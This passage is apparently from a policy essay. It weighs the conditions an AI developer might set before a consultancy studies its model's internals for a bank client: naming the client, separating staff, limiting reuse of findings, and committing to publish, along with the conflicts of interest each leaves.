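If the consultancy names its client, the developer can check whether the work is for a competitor or for someone who might misuse the results. HSCIC lacked this information about its re-use licences in 2014. But a developer that sells to banks also has a commercial interest in knowing which bank doubts its product. It could send that bank a salesperson or offer it a discount before the study is finished. The consultancy could instead name the client to an independent reviewer, who would tell the developer only whether there was a problem with the client. Naming the current client also doesn't tell the developer who might hire the consultancy later.

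Using separate staff would make leaks less likely: the people who see the model's activations would not work for other AI developers or on installing models, at least for a time. This condition depends on those people keeping secrets from colleagues who could profit from them. In a case that became public in 2023, a PwC tax partner in Australia signed confidentiality agreements while advising the government on new tax laws, then shared the plans with colleagues, and PwC used them to win multinational clients. Separating staff also does little about the conflict of interest over findings, since both teams have the same employer, unless the researchers' pay doesn't depend on the firm's other sales.

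A ban on reuse across clients targets the main way a consultancy makes money from what it learns. The developer could enforce it for files and code, but hardly for ideas. A complete ban could also be dangerous. If the study showed that the model often dropped missed payments from its summaries, every other lender using it would need to know. The ban should therefore allow the consultancy to report serious faults to the developer, and to warn other users if the developer does not act. The consultancy should retest any result it reuses, since Kalkar and colleagues warn that a finding about one setting may not apply in another.

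Publication is the most useful of the four for separating research from private advice. A consultancy that agrees in advance to publish its method and results, even if the answer is unfavourable, gives the public findings that otherwise only the bank would have bought. The bank's customer records and business plans can stay private. The developer might need a short delay to fix a dangerous fault, but it doesn't need a veto over publication. If the consultancy refuses to publish because the bank wants the answer to itself, the developer has good reason to treat the request as due diligence.

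Publication conflicts with the ban on reuse, because any client can use a method once it is public. That seems a good result for the research findings, and the ban can then cover only what remains confidential, such as details of the model's design.

Even with all four conditions, the consultancy may want a particular answer. Suppose the bank pays $300,000 for the study and would pay the same firm $8 million to install the model if the results were favorable. Naming the bank would not remove that incentive, and publication would help only if readers could see which tests the consultancy had left out. It would be better to follow the auditors' solution and have the bank hire one firm to judge the model and another to install it. Before letting the consultancy study anything beyond the public interface, the developer should ask whether the bank has done this.
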